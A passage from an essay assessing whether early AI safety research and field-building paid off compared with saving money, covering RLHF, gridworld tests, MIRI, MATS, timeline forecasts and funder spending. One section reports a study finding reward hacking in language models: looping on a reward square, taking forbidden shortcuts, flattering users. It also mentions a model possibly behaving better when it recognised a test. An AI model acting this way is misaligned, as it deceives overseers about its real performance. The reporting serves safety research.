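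By 2022, developers were using the 2017 method, which they call reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. It became a standard part of training. The robots and video games of 2017 had little in common with a chatbot, but the method carried over because it needs only a person who can say which of two results is better.

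Later work has replaced parts of the original method. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, describe newer methods that skip the second model and train directly on the choices, as well as reasoning models, which learn mainly from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Under the original method, models learn to exploit errors in the second model's ratings, and the newer methods lead to similar behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao give the example of OpenAI chat models that flattered their users.

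Measured by use, this early research kept far more of its value than the tenth that Ord guessed. But Ord also warned that others might have done the work anyway, which is plausible here. A company that wants to sell a chatbot has to make it do what customers ask, and roboticists had experimented with learning from human judgements before 2017. Suppose somebody else would have adapted the idea to language models two years later. Then the early work gave researchers two extra years to study the method's faults and companies two extra years to sell better products. The extra study probably made the world safer, but the better products may have brought the danger closer, so heavy use doesn't prove that the research reduced risk.

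### A list of problems from 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the most cited early attempt to describe what could go wrong. It lists five research problems about accidents. An AI system might do damage that its goal doesn't account for (side effects), or get a high score without doing the task (reward hacking). It might misbehave because checking its work takes a lot of time or money (scalable supervision), cause harm while trying things out (safe exploration), or fail when conditions differ from those in training (distributional shift).

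A year later a team led by Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, turned problems of this kind into AI Safety Gridworlds, nine tiny games played on a grid. In some, the player sees one score, while a hidden second score measures whether it did what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao converted the games to text and had four language models each play 100 rounds of every game. The table shows how GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, did on the games closest to the five problems. The best scores are approximate.

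| Problem from 2016 | Game | Visible score | Hidden score | Best hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Move a box without trapping it | 41 | 35 | 45 |
| Reward hacking | Race a boat around a track | 9 | 13 | 45 |
| Scalable supervision | Avoid a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | 28 | 13 | 40 |
| Safe exploration | Cross an island without entering the water | 46 | 46 | 45 |
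| Distributional shift | Reach the goal after the lava has moved | −34 | −34 | 40 |

In the boat race, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a square that gave a reward instead of going around the track. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed laps and got close to the best score. All four models took the forbidden shortcut whether or not anyone was watching.

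Some of these failures may come from confusion. Çağatan and Zhao didn't tell the models what the games were about, because they wanted to see how they would act in an unfamiliar setting. When they told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22. Confusion can also make a model look safe. In a game that tests whether a model resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

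Çağatan and Zhao found that rewarding smaller models for the visible score during training widened the gap between their visible and hidden scores. Changing the prompts, using larger models or adjusting how the training assigned credit didn't fix the problem.

So Amodei and colleagues foresaw the general form of at least some dangers ten years ahead, which counts against severe nearsightedness. A model released nine years after their list still did badly in three of the five games in the table. But none of the list's five headings clearly covers a model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it, as OpenAI's Astra may have done. The list also left out misuse, because it covered only accidents.

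Seeing a problem early didn't lead to an early solution. According to Çağatan and Zhao, people found most recent cases of reward hacking by probing models that companies had already built. They would presumably have done this without the list. The list probably did more by drawing researchers to the subject, the kind of benefit Ord thought could justify early research, though nobody has estimated how many it drew.

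### Two bets by one institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, pursued two large research programs in the 2010s, and its leaders have since assessed each. The first, Agent Foundations, was MIRI's main focus from 2013. It is mathematical work on what it means for something to have goals and make decisions, especially when it is part of the world it reasons about. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI prioritized the second, an engineering project to find new foundations for AI.

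The second project was supposed to avoid gradient descent, the method of adjusting a model in many small steps that developers use to train nearly all current AI. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, who ran the institute, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether his team had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI's leaders also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI spent just over $7.4 million on all its activities in 2020.

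In a comment under MIRI's 2025 appeal for donations, an employee said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced "(essentially) nothing" but still called it "absolutely the right bet". That push was probably the end of this project. The employee may be right that it was a good bet that failed. But MIRI kept most of the project secret for fear of speeding up AI, so outsiders can't check its initial chances of success or what it left behind.

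The mathematical agenda is harder to judge. MIRI (2024) announced in June that it was parting with the Agent Foundations team, whose members would continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. The announcement also praised the team's work, and an employee later called the agenda a "slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

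Few people now work on agent foundations. A language model identified 2,328 safety papers among those accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, and classified 27 of them as agent foundations. A 2025 list of technical safety organisations includes about eight full-time researchers on the subject out of roughly 620. Both shares are close to 1 percent, and both are probably too low, because much of the mathematics was published outside those conferences and the list omits many independent researchers.

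Mathematical results hardly go out of date, so the early work is probably as correct as it ever was. But there is little sign that developers use it to train or test models, and it can't protect anyone unless it is applied. Ord thought a long chain of difficult research had to start early. This research had eleven years, and its own sponsors thought it would still finish too late. Funders of long chains therefore also need to ask whether the last step could be finished in time.

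The topics of the conference papers also changed quickly. From 2020 to 2022 the largest safety topic was adversarial robustness, or keeping a model reliable when someone designs inputs to make it fail. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on monitoring, scheming and tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. Adversarial robustness still has 298 papers and is the third largest topic. These counts measure what researchers work on, so they can't show whether a 2019 result helped anyone in 2026.

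### How fast the field grew

Ord's hopes for early labour rested mostly on growth, and the field has grown by every available measure:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff | 300 in 2022 | 600 in 2025 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and other non-technical staff | 100 in 2022 | 500 in 2025 | 71% |
| Safety papers at three large conferences | 9 in 2019 | 744 in 2025 | 109% |
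| Safety papers as a share of all papers there | 0.3% in 2019 | 6.1% in 2025 | 62% |

A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a study that found similar growth in earlier years. New preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, or about 80 percent a year. But posts, which are easy to publish, grew much faster than preprints.

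The staff counts are rough. About 60 percent of the non-technical staff in the 2025 list work for organisations that already existed in 2022, so the earlier estimate of 100 probably missed some of them, and part of the fivefold increase comes from better counting. Someone at one Cambridge centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on the relevant risks. Other errors make the count too low. The list includes ten researchers at a Berkeley centre that estimated it had about 18, and it leaves out many Chinese groups and university researchers who don't call their work AI safety.

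The number of technical AI safety staff from 2010 to 2025 fits a curve that rises by 21 percent a year. The curve seems to be based on each organisation's 2025 staff count, applied to every year since it was founded, which overstates the early numbers and understates the growth. Without correcting for this, the curve implies about 76 people in 2014, when Ord wrote, and an eightfold increase over the next eleven years, while an investment earning 7 percent a year would have doubled.

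The eightfold increase is an impressive return only if early field-building caused it. Suppose the people of 2014 caused a share *s* of all later growth and the rest would have happened without them. The part of the field they can claim is then 1 + 7.1 × *s* times its original size:

| Share of the growth that early people caused | Multiple after 11 years | Equivalent yearly return |
|---|---|---|
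| 10% | 1.7 | 5% |
| 15% | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50% | 4.6 | 15% |
| 90% | 7.4 | 20% |

To match a 7 percent return, early people would need to have caused about 15 percent of the growth. To match the 20 percent a year that Cook once assumed for money in effective altruism, they would need to have caused 90 percent. These calculations count early workers' whole working lives as time spent recruiting, although they spent most of their time on research, so the return on the hours they spent recruiting was higher. But the calculations ignore anyone who was recruited and later left.

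The timing of the growth in safety papers suggests that outside events caused much of it. The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and papers written in response to it would have started to appear at about the time of this growth. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954, or about 16 percent, in 2026.

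A paper's links to safety funders or organisations don't settle who deserves the credit for it. A professor with no safety funding may have chosen her topic because of a paper that a safety funder paid for, while a researcher at a safety organisation might have written the same paper at a university. The search for links also missed roughly a tenth of affiliations. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of the field, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the papers, and the next most common funder appears in ten.

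### What one training programme achieved

Training programmes are easier to examine closely because their trainees can be surveyed. MATS, which started as an alignment research fellowship, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. It is one of the largest programmes and is the lead organisation on 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation. It reports that about 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and that 10 percent founded organisations in the field.

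The survey behind MATS (2026) had 123 respondents from its first eight rounds. Of the 106 whom the analysis could match to later rounds, about 64 percent had published something since. The most common explanations of how the programme had helped were:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
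| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |

The MATS alumni survey was voluntary, and according to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented. Only ten respondents listed the fifth round, which had 63 participants, as their most recent. The written summary also doesn't match the tables. The share working at safety organisations is 50 to 80 percent or more in the summary, but 83 to 100 percent in the table. According to the summary, few people named skills, but skills rank first in the table. The safest conclusion is that MATS's successful alumni mostly stayed in the field.

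Some of these scholars might have entered the field anyway. During its fifth round, MATS asked its 63 scholars what they might have done that winter without the programme, allowing several answers. About 24 percent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 percent said a job at a technology company outside alignment. Suppose 80 in every 100 scholars stay in the field, including all 24 who would have done research alone. The programme then added at most 56 people per 100, and fewer if some of the others would also have entered without it. Mentoring may still have made those 24 better researchers.

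The value of one more trainee is probably falling. An April 2026 estimate put the number of people who would finish AI safety fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, about twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. Organisations now say they lack senior researchers to supervise the newcomers. This shortage supports Ord's case for early training, because someone who entered in 2016 could be supervising several people today, while someone who enters in late 2026 will need supervision during what may be the most important years.

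### Early choices of direction

MIRI is the clearest example of course setting that worked. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Around 2003 he decided he had been wrong, and the institute turned to making AI safe. Changing course was easy because so few people were involved. If he had changed his mind in 2012, after the institute had spent six years building communities around its ideas, he would have had many more people to persuade.

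MIRI's next big change came in 2023, when it made policy and public communication its main priorities, ahead of research. Its leaders had been surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the risk of extinction. At a meeting in the US Senate, the majority leader began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

If the public had been ready to listen for years, MIRI wasted time by talking mainly to technical people. But MIRI also attributes the public's interest partly to the models behind ChatGPT and the public warnings of leading AI scientists. Neither existed in 2015, so outreach then might have reached nobody. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, and one person at MIRI disagreed with the new direction, arguing that the institute had a greater advantage in research.

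A third choice, which affected the whole field, was to prepare researchers in most training programmes. In 2026 organisations had trouble hiring experienced managers, operations staff, grantmakers and people who understand both technology and government. A few dozen people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. In 2014 Ord worried that a community might train specialists when it needed people with more general skills, and something close to this happened. Redirecting a few programmes in 2018 would probably have been cheap. Still, training researchers wasn't obviously a bad choice, because the field needed them and they produced many of today's most useful tests.

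### Safety researchers who built AI companies

Early field-building can also increase the danger. The 2016 list of safety problems had six authors. Two of them, Amodei and Olah, later helped found Anthropic, and a third, John Schulman, had already helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which also funded MIRI, granted OpenAI $30 million and took a seat on its board. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by interesting many people in it and helping DeepMind get funding.

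The general charge is plausible, though Altman had no reason to be careful about the claim and may have been partly joking. People who spread the idea that AI could soon become enormously powerful were also advertising AI to investors and ambitious engineers, and some of the people they trained were good at building it.

The usual reply is that others would have built these companies anyway, and that it is better for people who worry about the risks to be inside them. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there were left (Fortune 2024). He thought the others had given up one by one. That year OpenAI also disbanded the team it had set up to solve the alignment problem within four years. Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said it had struggled to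 get the compute it needed.

But AI companies also do a large share of the safety research. In the 2025 list, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together employ about 85 of the 620 technical safety researchers, and researchers at Google DeepMind wrote or co-wrote 107 of the conference papers. The study in which AI agents fixed known faults in language models came from Anthropic, which could give the agents an early version of one of its own models. Anthropic's co-founders could pledge to give away most of their shares only because they had built an AI company.

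We can roughly estimate how much extra safety work would make up for bringing the danger closer. If the total amount of safety work keeps growing by 26 percent a year, the rate for technical staff, about a fifth less work will have been done if the danger arrives a year sooner. The people who caused that acceleration would need to have raised the total by 26 percent to make up the shortfall, or by about 2 percent if they brought the danger forward by a month. Nobody knows whether early safety people moved the date by a month, a year or not at all. The estimate also leaves out anything else a delay would have allowed, such as time to pass laws.

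### Judging from one history

In 2026 a curator of the EA Forum reposted Ord's Global Priorities Project essay with a poll about whether the community had divided its resources well over the intervening twelve years. The curator also asked whether it should have concentrated more on money, power, general skills and the size of the community. One commenter thought there was still too little talent and influence for problems this big, and that people had several times pulled resources out of things that were growing well. Another wanted more spending on community growth, modeled on the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose careers that do good. A third thought people who expect AI soon had too much weight in the discussion.

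These are opinions, mostly from members of the community they were judging, and nobody can compare that community with one that chose differently. If MIRI's donors had put their money in an index fund in 2013, they would have more to spend now, but there might be fewer people to fund.

People are also more likely to remember successes than failures. Suppose one early project in ten is useful, and people are nine times as likely to remember a useful project as a useless one. Then half of the projects they remember will be useful. The three kinds of work traced here are all famous, so their mixed results are compatible with Ord's guess that early research loses nine tenths of its value. Most failures also get less publicity than that of MIRI's engineering project, since few organisations announce that their main research has failed.

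The record is better at ruling out extreme claims than at supporting precise ones. Research on specific dangers can be useful even when it comes ten years early, since the 2017 training method is in use and the 2016 problems are still with us. Most recent safety papers come from people with no visible tie to the organisations that did the early training and recruitment, so those efforts didn't produce all of the field's growth. Their share of the growth could be 10 percent or 60 percent. As the table of returns shows, early field-building was about as good as a savings plan at 10 percent and far better at 60 percent.

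Funders could have better evidence in a decade if they asked for it now. The MIRI employee wrote that people there are about right when they estimate a project's chance of working, but MIRI has published no list of forecasts and results to check this against. A funder could ask every grantee to write down what the work should have changed by 2028, how likely that is, and who would probably do the work if the grantee didn't, and then publish the answers for failures as well as successes.

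## How much time is left, and what saved money earns

Whether recruiting people early beats saving the money depends on how many years the recruits have to work before the danger arrives, and on how much the savings would earn. Both numbers were guesses in 2014 and still are. Since then, forecasts of when the danger will arrive have spread much further apart, and saved money has produced some very large gains and losses.

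### The current forecasts

The shortest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, whose judgements Gan's scenario relies on. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its head, Sam Altman, has said it may miss that date, according to the news site The Gentle Light. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, forecast it in 2047.

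| Who | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
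| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 or 2050, if before 2100 |

The two groups disagree by about two decades, and their definitions explain little of that gap, because AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would also meet the panel's definition. The panel's view is even later than its median of 2050 suggests. That median assumes most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the panel gave an 80 percent chance, so its implied chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent. But the panel answered in April and May, before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecast.

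The median dates Ord used in 2014 were 2040 for all the experts and 2050 for the top researchers, which were then 26 and 36 years away. The panel's date of 2050 is now 24 years away. Only the slowest current forecast still leaves roughly as much time as his advice assumed.

The short forecasts have also been unstable. The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, had AI automating coding in 2027, though Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, says its own forecasts were already later than that. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that by the end of 2025 the group had moved the date into the 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made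 only slight changes in August, and three months later the group was forecasting a superhuman researcher in 2027. A funder who adjusted her budget after each announcement would have slowed her spending and then sped it up again within a year.

The main reason for the last change was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent, so either that model or the new estimate is badly wrong. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times.

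Most of the group's other methods also point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but they aren't independent checks, because some extrapolate Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI does, or what staff report about their own productivity. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. A funder can reasonably put much more weight on the next two years because of the forecast, without treating 2027 as settled.

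### Two years, ten years and twenty-five

The table shows how much can happen before the danger arrives if that takes 2, 10 or 25 years. The field's growth rate of 21 percent a year is fitted to the number of technical safety staff from 2010 to 2025. The last row uses the two depreciation rates that Cook's guesses about research implied.

| | 2 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar at 5% a year | $1.10 | $1.63 | $3.39 |
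| A dollar at 15% a year | $1.32 | $4.05 | $32.92 |
| Size of the field, now = 1 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 117 |
| Two-year research steps, one after another | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Today's research still useful, at 3% and 12% depreciation | 94% and 79% | 74% and 30% | 47% and 5% |

With two years left, interest is worth little and training new people takes too long. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, the funder known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, made a first grant of $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The first round of MATS had five fellows, and it now runs several rounds a year with around 100 fellows each. A funder who needed results within two years would have had little to show for the grant. A two-year timeline therefore favours Cotton-Barratt's view, with money going to specific research by people who can start at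 once. The only good reason to hold money back is an expectation that AI will soon do the research far more cheaply, or that the last months will be much more dangerous than the earlier ones.

Ten years is long enough to follow Ord's order of work, building capacity first and doing much of the specific research later. It leaves time for five successive two-year steps, and for recruits to train and then recruit others. Early recruiters would need to have caused about 11 percent of the field's growth to match an investment earning 5 percent, and 53 percent to match one earning 15 percent. So over ten years, recruiting probably beats an ordinary portfolio but may not beat a very good one.

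A 25-year timeline is the best case for both patient philanthropy and movement building. By then, research on today's models could lose nearly all its value, while even slow-growing investments would more than triple. The largest numbers in the last column are the least believable, though. Growth of 21 percent a year would turn 600 technical staff into about 70,000, but the field would run out of easily persuaded people long before that, and very few investors earn 15 percent a year for 25 years.

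### Splitting the budget

A funder who can't choose between these spans can divide her money among them. Suppose the danger comes within two years with probability *p*, and otherwise much later. Money she spends now counts in both cases. Money she saves counts only in the late case, when each dollar has become *m* dollars, and a dollar's worth of early work is still worth *k*. With logarithmic returns, as on Cotton-Barratt's curve, she wants the share *x* that makes

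*p* × ln(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(*kx* + *m*(1 − *x*))

as large as possible. The answer is

*x* = *p* × *m* / (*m* − *k*),

or everything, if the formula gives more than 1 or if early work gains value as fast as money does. When early work neither gains nor loses value (*k* = 1), the shares to spend within the two years are:

| Chance of danger within two years | Later date in 10 years, money earns 5% | 10 years, 15% | 25 years, 5% | 25 years, 15% |
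|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| 25% | 65% | 33% | 35% | 26% |
| 50% | 100% | 66% | 71% | 52% |

The share she spends early is never smaller than the chance of early danger. On a logarithmic curve the first dollars do the most good, so leaving nothing for one of the dates is the worst mistake she can make. If unspent money would quadruple in ten years, someone who read the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent as the chance of danger within two years would spend between 46 and 86 percent of her money in those two years. Someone who put the chance at 5 percent would spend about 7 percent.

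The rule is for a funder who controls the whole budget, so a small donor should first look at what other funders are doing. It also fails if a small effort achieves nothing, as at the bottom of Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve. Half the budget might then be too little at either date, and the funder would do better to spend it all at one.

### What saved money has earned

Cook and Corlouer's 2022 estimates of the money behind effective altruism included $17 billion held by Sam Bankman-Fried, more than half of the total. The collapse of FTX wiped out that $17 billion. To make up the loss, the remaining money would have needed at least 5 years growing at 15 percent a year, or at least 14 years at 5 percent.

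Stakes in AI companies, by contrast, rose in value. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported that Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to around $350 billion that autumn. It was $965 billion by June 2026, according to Gamboa (2026), in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) put it at $1.5 trillion at the November 2026 listing, or $1.1 trillion without stock options and similar claims. That is six to eight times its value 14 months earlier. Early owners gained somewhat less, because the company kept issuing new shares to raise money, including about $105 billion in the listing and the accompanying private sale.

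In 2025, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's machine-written page *Dustin Moskovitz*. If the stake was worth $500 million at the September 2025 price, it would have been worth $3 billion to $4 billion at the listing, ignoring dilution. The gain would be at least seven times what Coefficient gave to AI safety in all of 2025. People who argued in 2025 for holding such shares instead of giving the money away were right about the return.

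It is harder to say whether that was the better choice for safety. Many of the field's donors own shares in the same few companies, so their wealth rises and falls together. If the good that money does grows with its logarithm, losing half the field's money does as much harm as doubling it does good. An even bet between the two then has no expected benefit, even though it raises the expected amount of money.

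There is a real risk that share prices will fall. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq share index had lost more than 11 percent since early October, and that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and ended their first day at $97.17. Anthropic needs $451.6 billion to pay for its computing and infrastructure commitments through 2030, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue had not grown in the two months to the end of November, according to a report that appeared beside EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

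Another problem with using these gains to justify saving is that *m* in the splitting rule is what money earns if the danger comes *late*. AI shares have done well because AI has advanced quickly, and they would probably do worse in the slow case, which is the only one that leaves many years to use the savings. A funder who sets *m* at 15 percent because her shares earned far more than that last year is likely to save too much. The return in the fast case matters more for a funder who expects to spend most of her money in the last months of a fast advance, as MacAskill and Davidson suggest.

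### What the funders did in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has sharply increased its commitments to AI safety. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. For most other funders, the best source is the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which warns that many of its numbers are guesses and that some money may be listed twice.

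| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | 2026 as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | about 5–10% of its main donors' fortune |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | advises other donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | about 0.15% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | unknown |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | unknown |

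The percentage for Coefficient is uncertain because Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) gives Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune as $20 billion in its headline and Moskovitz's as $10 billion in the text. On those figures, the 2025 commitments were 1.8 to 3.5 percent of the fortune. All these shares are a little too high, since some of Coefficient's money comes from other donors. Two years at the 2026 pace would use 10 to 20 percent of the fortune. Under the splitting rule, if money quadruples in ten years, spending that share makes sense for someone who thinks there is an 8 to 15 percent chance of danger within two years. But the couple also fund global health and farm animal welfare, so they are not saving all the rest for AI.

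Coefficient's 2026 total counts money when it is committed, so some of the billion will pay for work in 2027 and later. The total includes more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, and probably also $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, over three.

Coefficient gives several reasons for the pace. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it wants the field to be ready for a wave of new donors. It also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If savings earn 15 percent a year, that claim has to mean that a dollar today does more good than $1.32 in 2028. This is easy to believe for a new organisation that takes two years to build, but harder for a grant that only adds chips to experiments already under way.

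In March Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because he preferred to create organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. Six months later, giving was on course for nearly three times the 2025 total. Berger also wrote that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress better than he had, but noted that extrapolating from recent trends is how bubbles form. One Coefficient team plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different dates.

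Coefficient's main limit now is staff time. This helps explain its larger grants, such as $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, because a grantmaker who can investigate only so many proposals a year moves more money by approving bigger ones. The limit also means that Coefficient probably couldn't spend much faster, even if faster spending were better.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is much richer and spends much more slowly. Its latest tax filing values its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 percent of that value, and the bulletin counts none of it as AI safety. In March it said it would invest at least $1 billion over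 the next year. By December it had approved that much and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026). The $1 billion is 0.6 percent of its assets, while a 5 percent return would bring in more than $8 billion.

The foundation doesn't describe this as a plan to save. It says its work is just beginning, and in March it promised to build its capacity and recruit an executive director. The bulletin lists two people working on AI safety there, compared with 70 at Coefficient. The foundation's OpenAI shares are also harder to sell than Anthropic shares, because OpenAI isn't listed yet. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation's larger promise, $25 billion for causes such as health and the effects of AI, has no time frame. Spending that much at $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

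A forum post, *$1 billion is not enough*, argues that the foundation should give far more now, because spending will only get harder as the endowment grows. According to the post, if the foundation can't spend 13 percent of $150 billion well, it will do no better with a large part of $15 trillion. The $15 trillion figure is far-fetched. The post puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at 27 percent, so the company would have to be worth more than $55 trillion. But the argument holds for much smaller growth, because a foundation that waits until it is rich to learn how to give will have to learn with larger sums and perhaps less time.

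The donors with Anthropic shares have hardly started giving. Nobody has published how much they gave to AI safety in either year. The seven co-founders each sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, and the total is less than 2 percent of what they have promised to charity. UNN also reports that the company describes the promises as revocable and not legally binding. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore 2026) presents the promises as a response to inequality and reports that Amodei worries about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A funder who saves less because she expects this money to go to AI safety is relying on promises that the co-founders can withdraw and may have meant for other causes.

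### If development slows down

All the short forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues want to slow it with an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. OpenAI has tried something much smaller. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September. By December the company was planning to release a new model, GPT-6.2 Cyber. A funder can ignore a two-week delay, because money earning 15 percent a year grows by only about half a percent in that time.

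If a slowdown moved the danger from two years away to four, money held at 15 percent a year would grow by 75 percent instead of 32, and researchers could finish two of the two-year steps instead of one. The total amount of safety work done before the danger would also rise by almost half if it keeps growing by 21 percent a year, so on a logarithmic curve an extra hour of work today would be worth about a third less.

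But slower progress also keeps today's research useful for longer, if Gan is right that safety knowledge goes out of date as the models change. It also gives new recruits time to become useful. Urgent research becomes less valuable, while training, new institutions and research that takes many successive steps become more valuable. A slowdown may therefore change what a funder should buy more than how much she should spend.

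The case for waiting for AI researchers depends on whether AI progress slows or stops. Suppose the danger is 16 months away, the price of research halves every 12 months, a unit of early research is worth two late ones, and developers need 6 months to turn findings into protection. By the earlier rule, waiting wins only if the danger is at least 18 months away, so the funder should spend now. If progress runs at half speed, the danger is 32 months away and the price halves every 24 months. Developers still need 6 months, so the threshold rises only to 30 months, and waiting wins. In a complete pause the price stops falling, so the pause is a good time to pay human researchers, who can keep studying existing models.

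A slowdown would probably also cut the value of AI shares, and this can reverse the advice to save. Suppose a funder sees a 50 percent chance of danger within two years and otherwise expects it in ten. If her money earns 15 percent, under the splitting rule she should spend 66 percent of it now. Then a slowdown becomes likely enough to lower the chance of early danger to a third. If her savings still earn 15 percent, she should spend 44 percent. If they earn only 5 percent because AI companies have stalled, she should spend 86 percent, more than before the slowdown became likely.

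Money that might help bring about a slowdown has the earliest deadline. A campaign for a pause is most useful before a superhuman AI researcher exists, and the AI Futures Project forecasts one in about a year. Nobody has shown how much a dollar of campaigning raises the chance of a pause, but a funder who believes the forecast and thinks money can help at all would have little reason to save her campaign budget for later.
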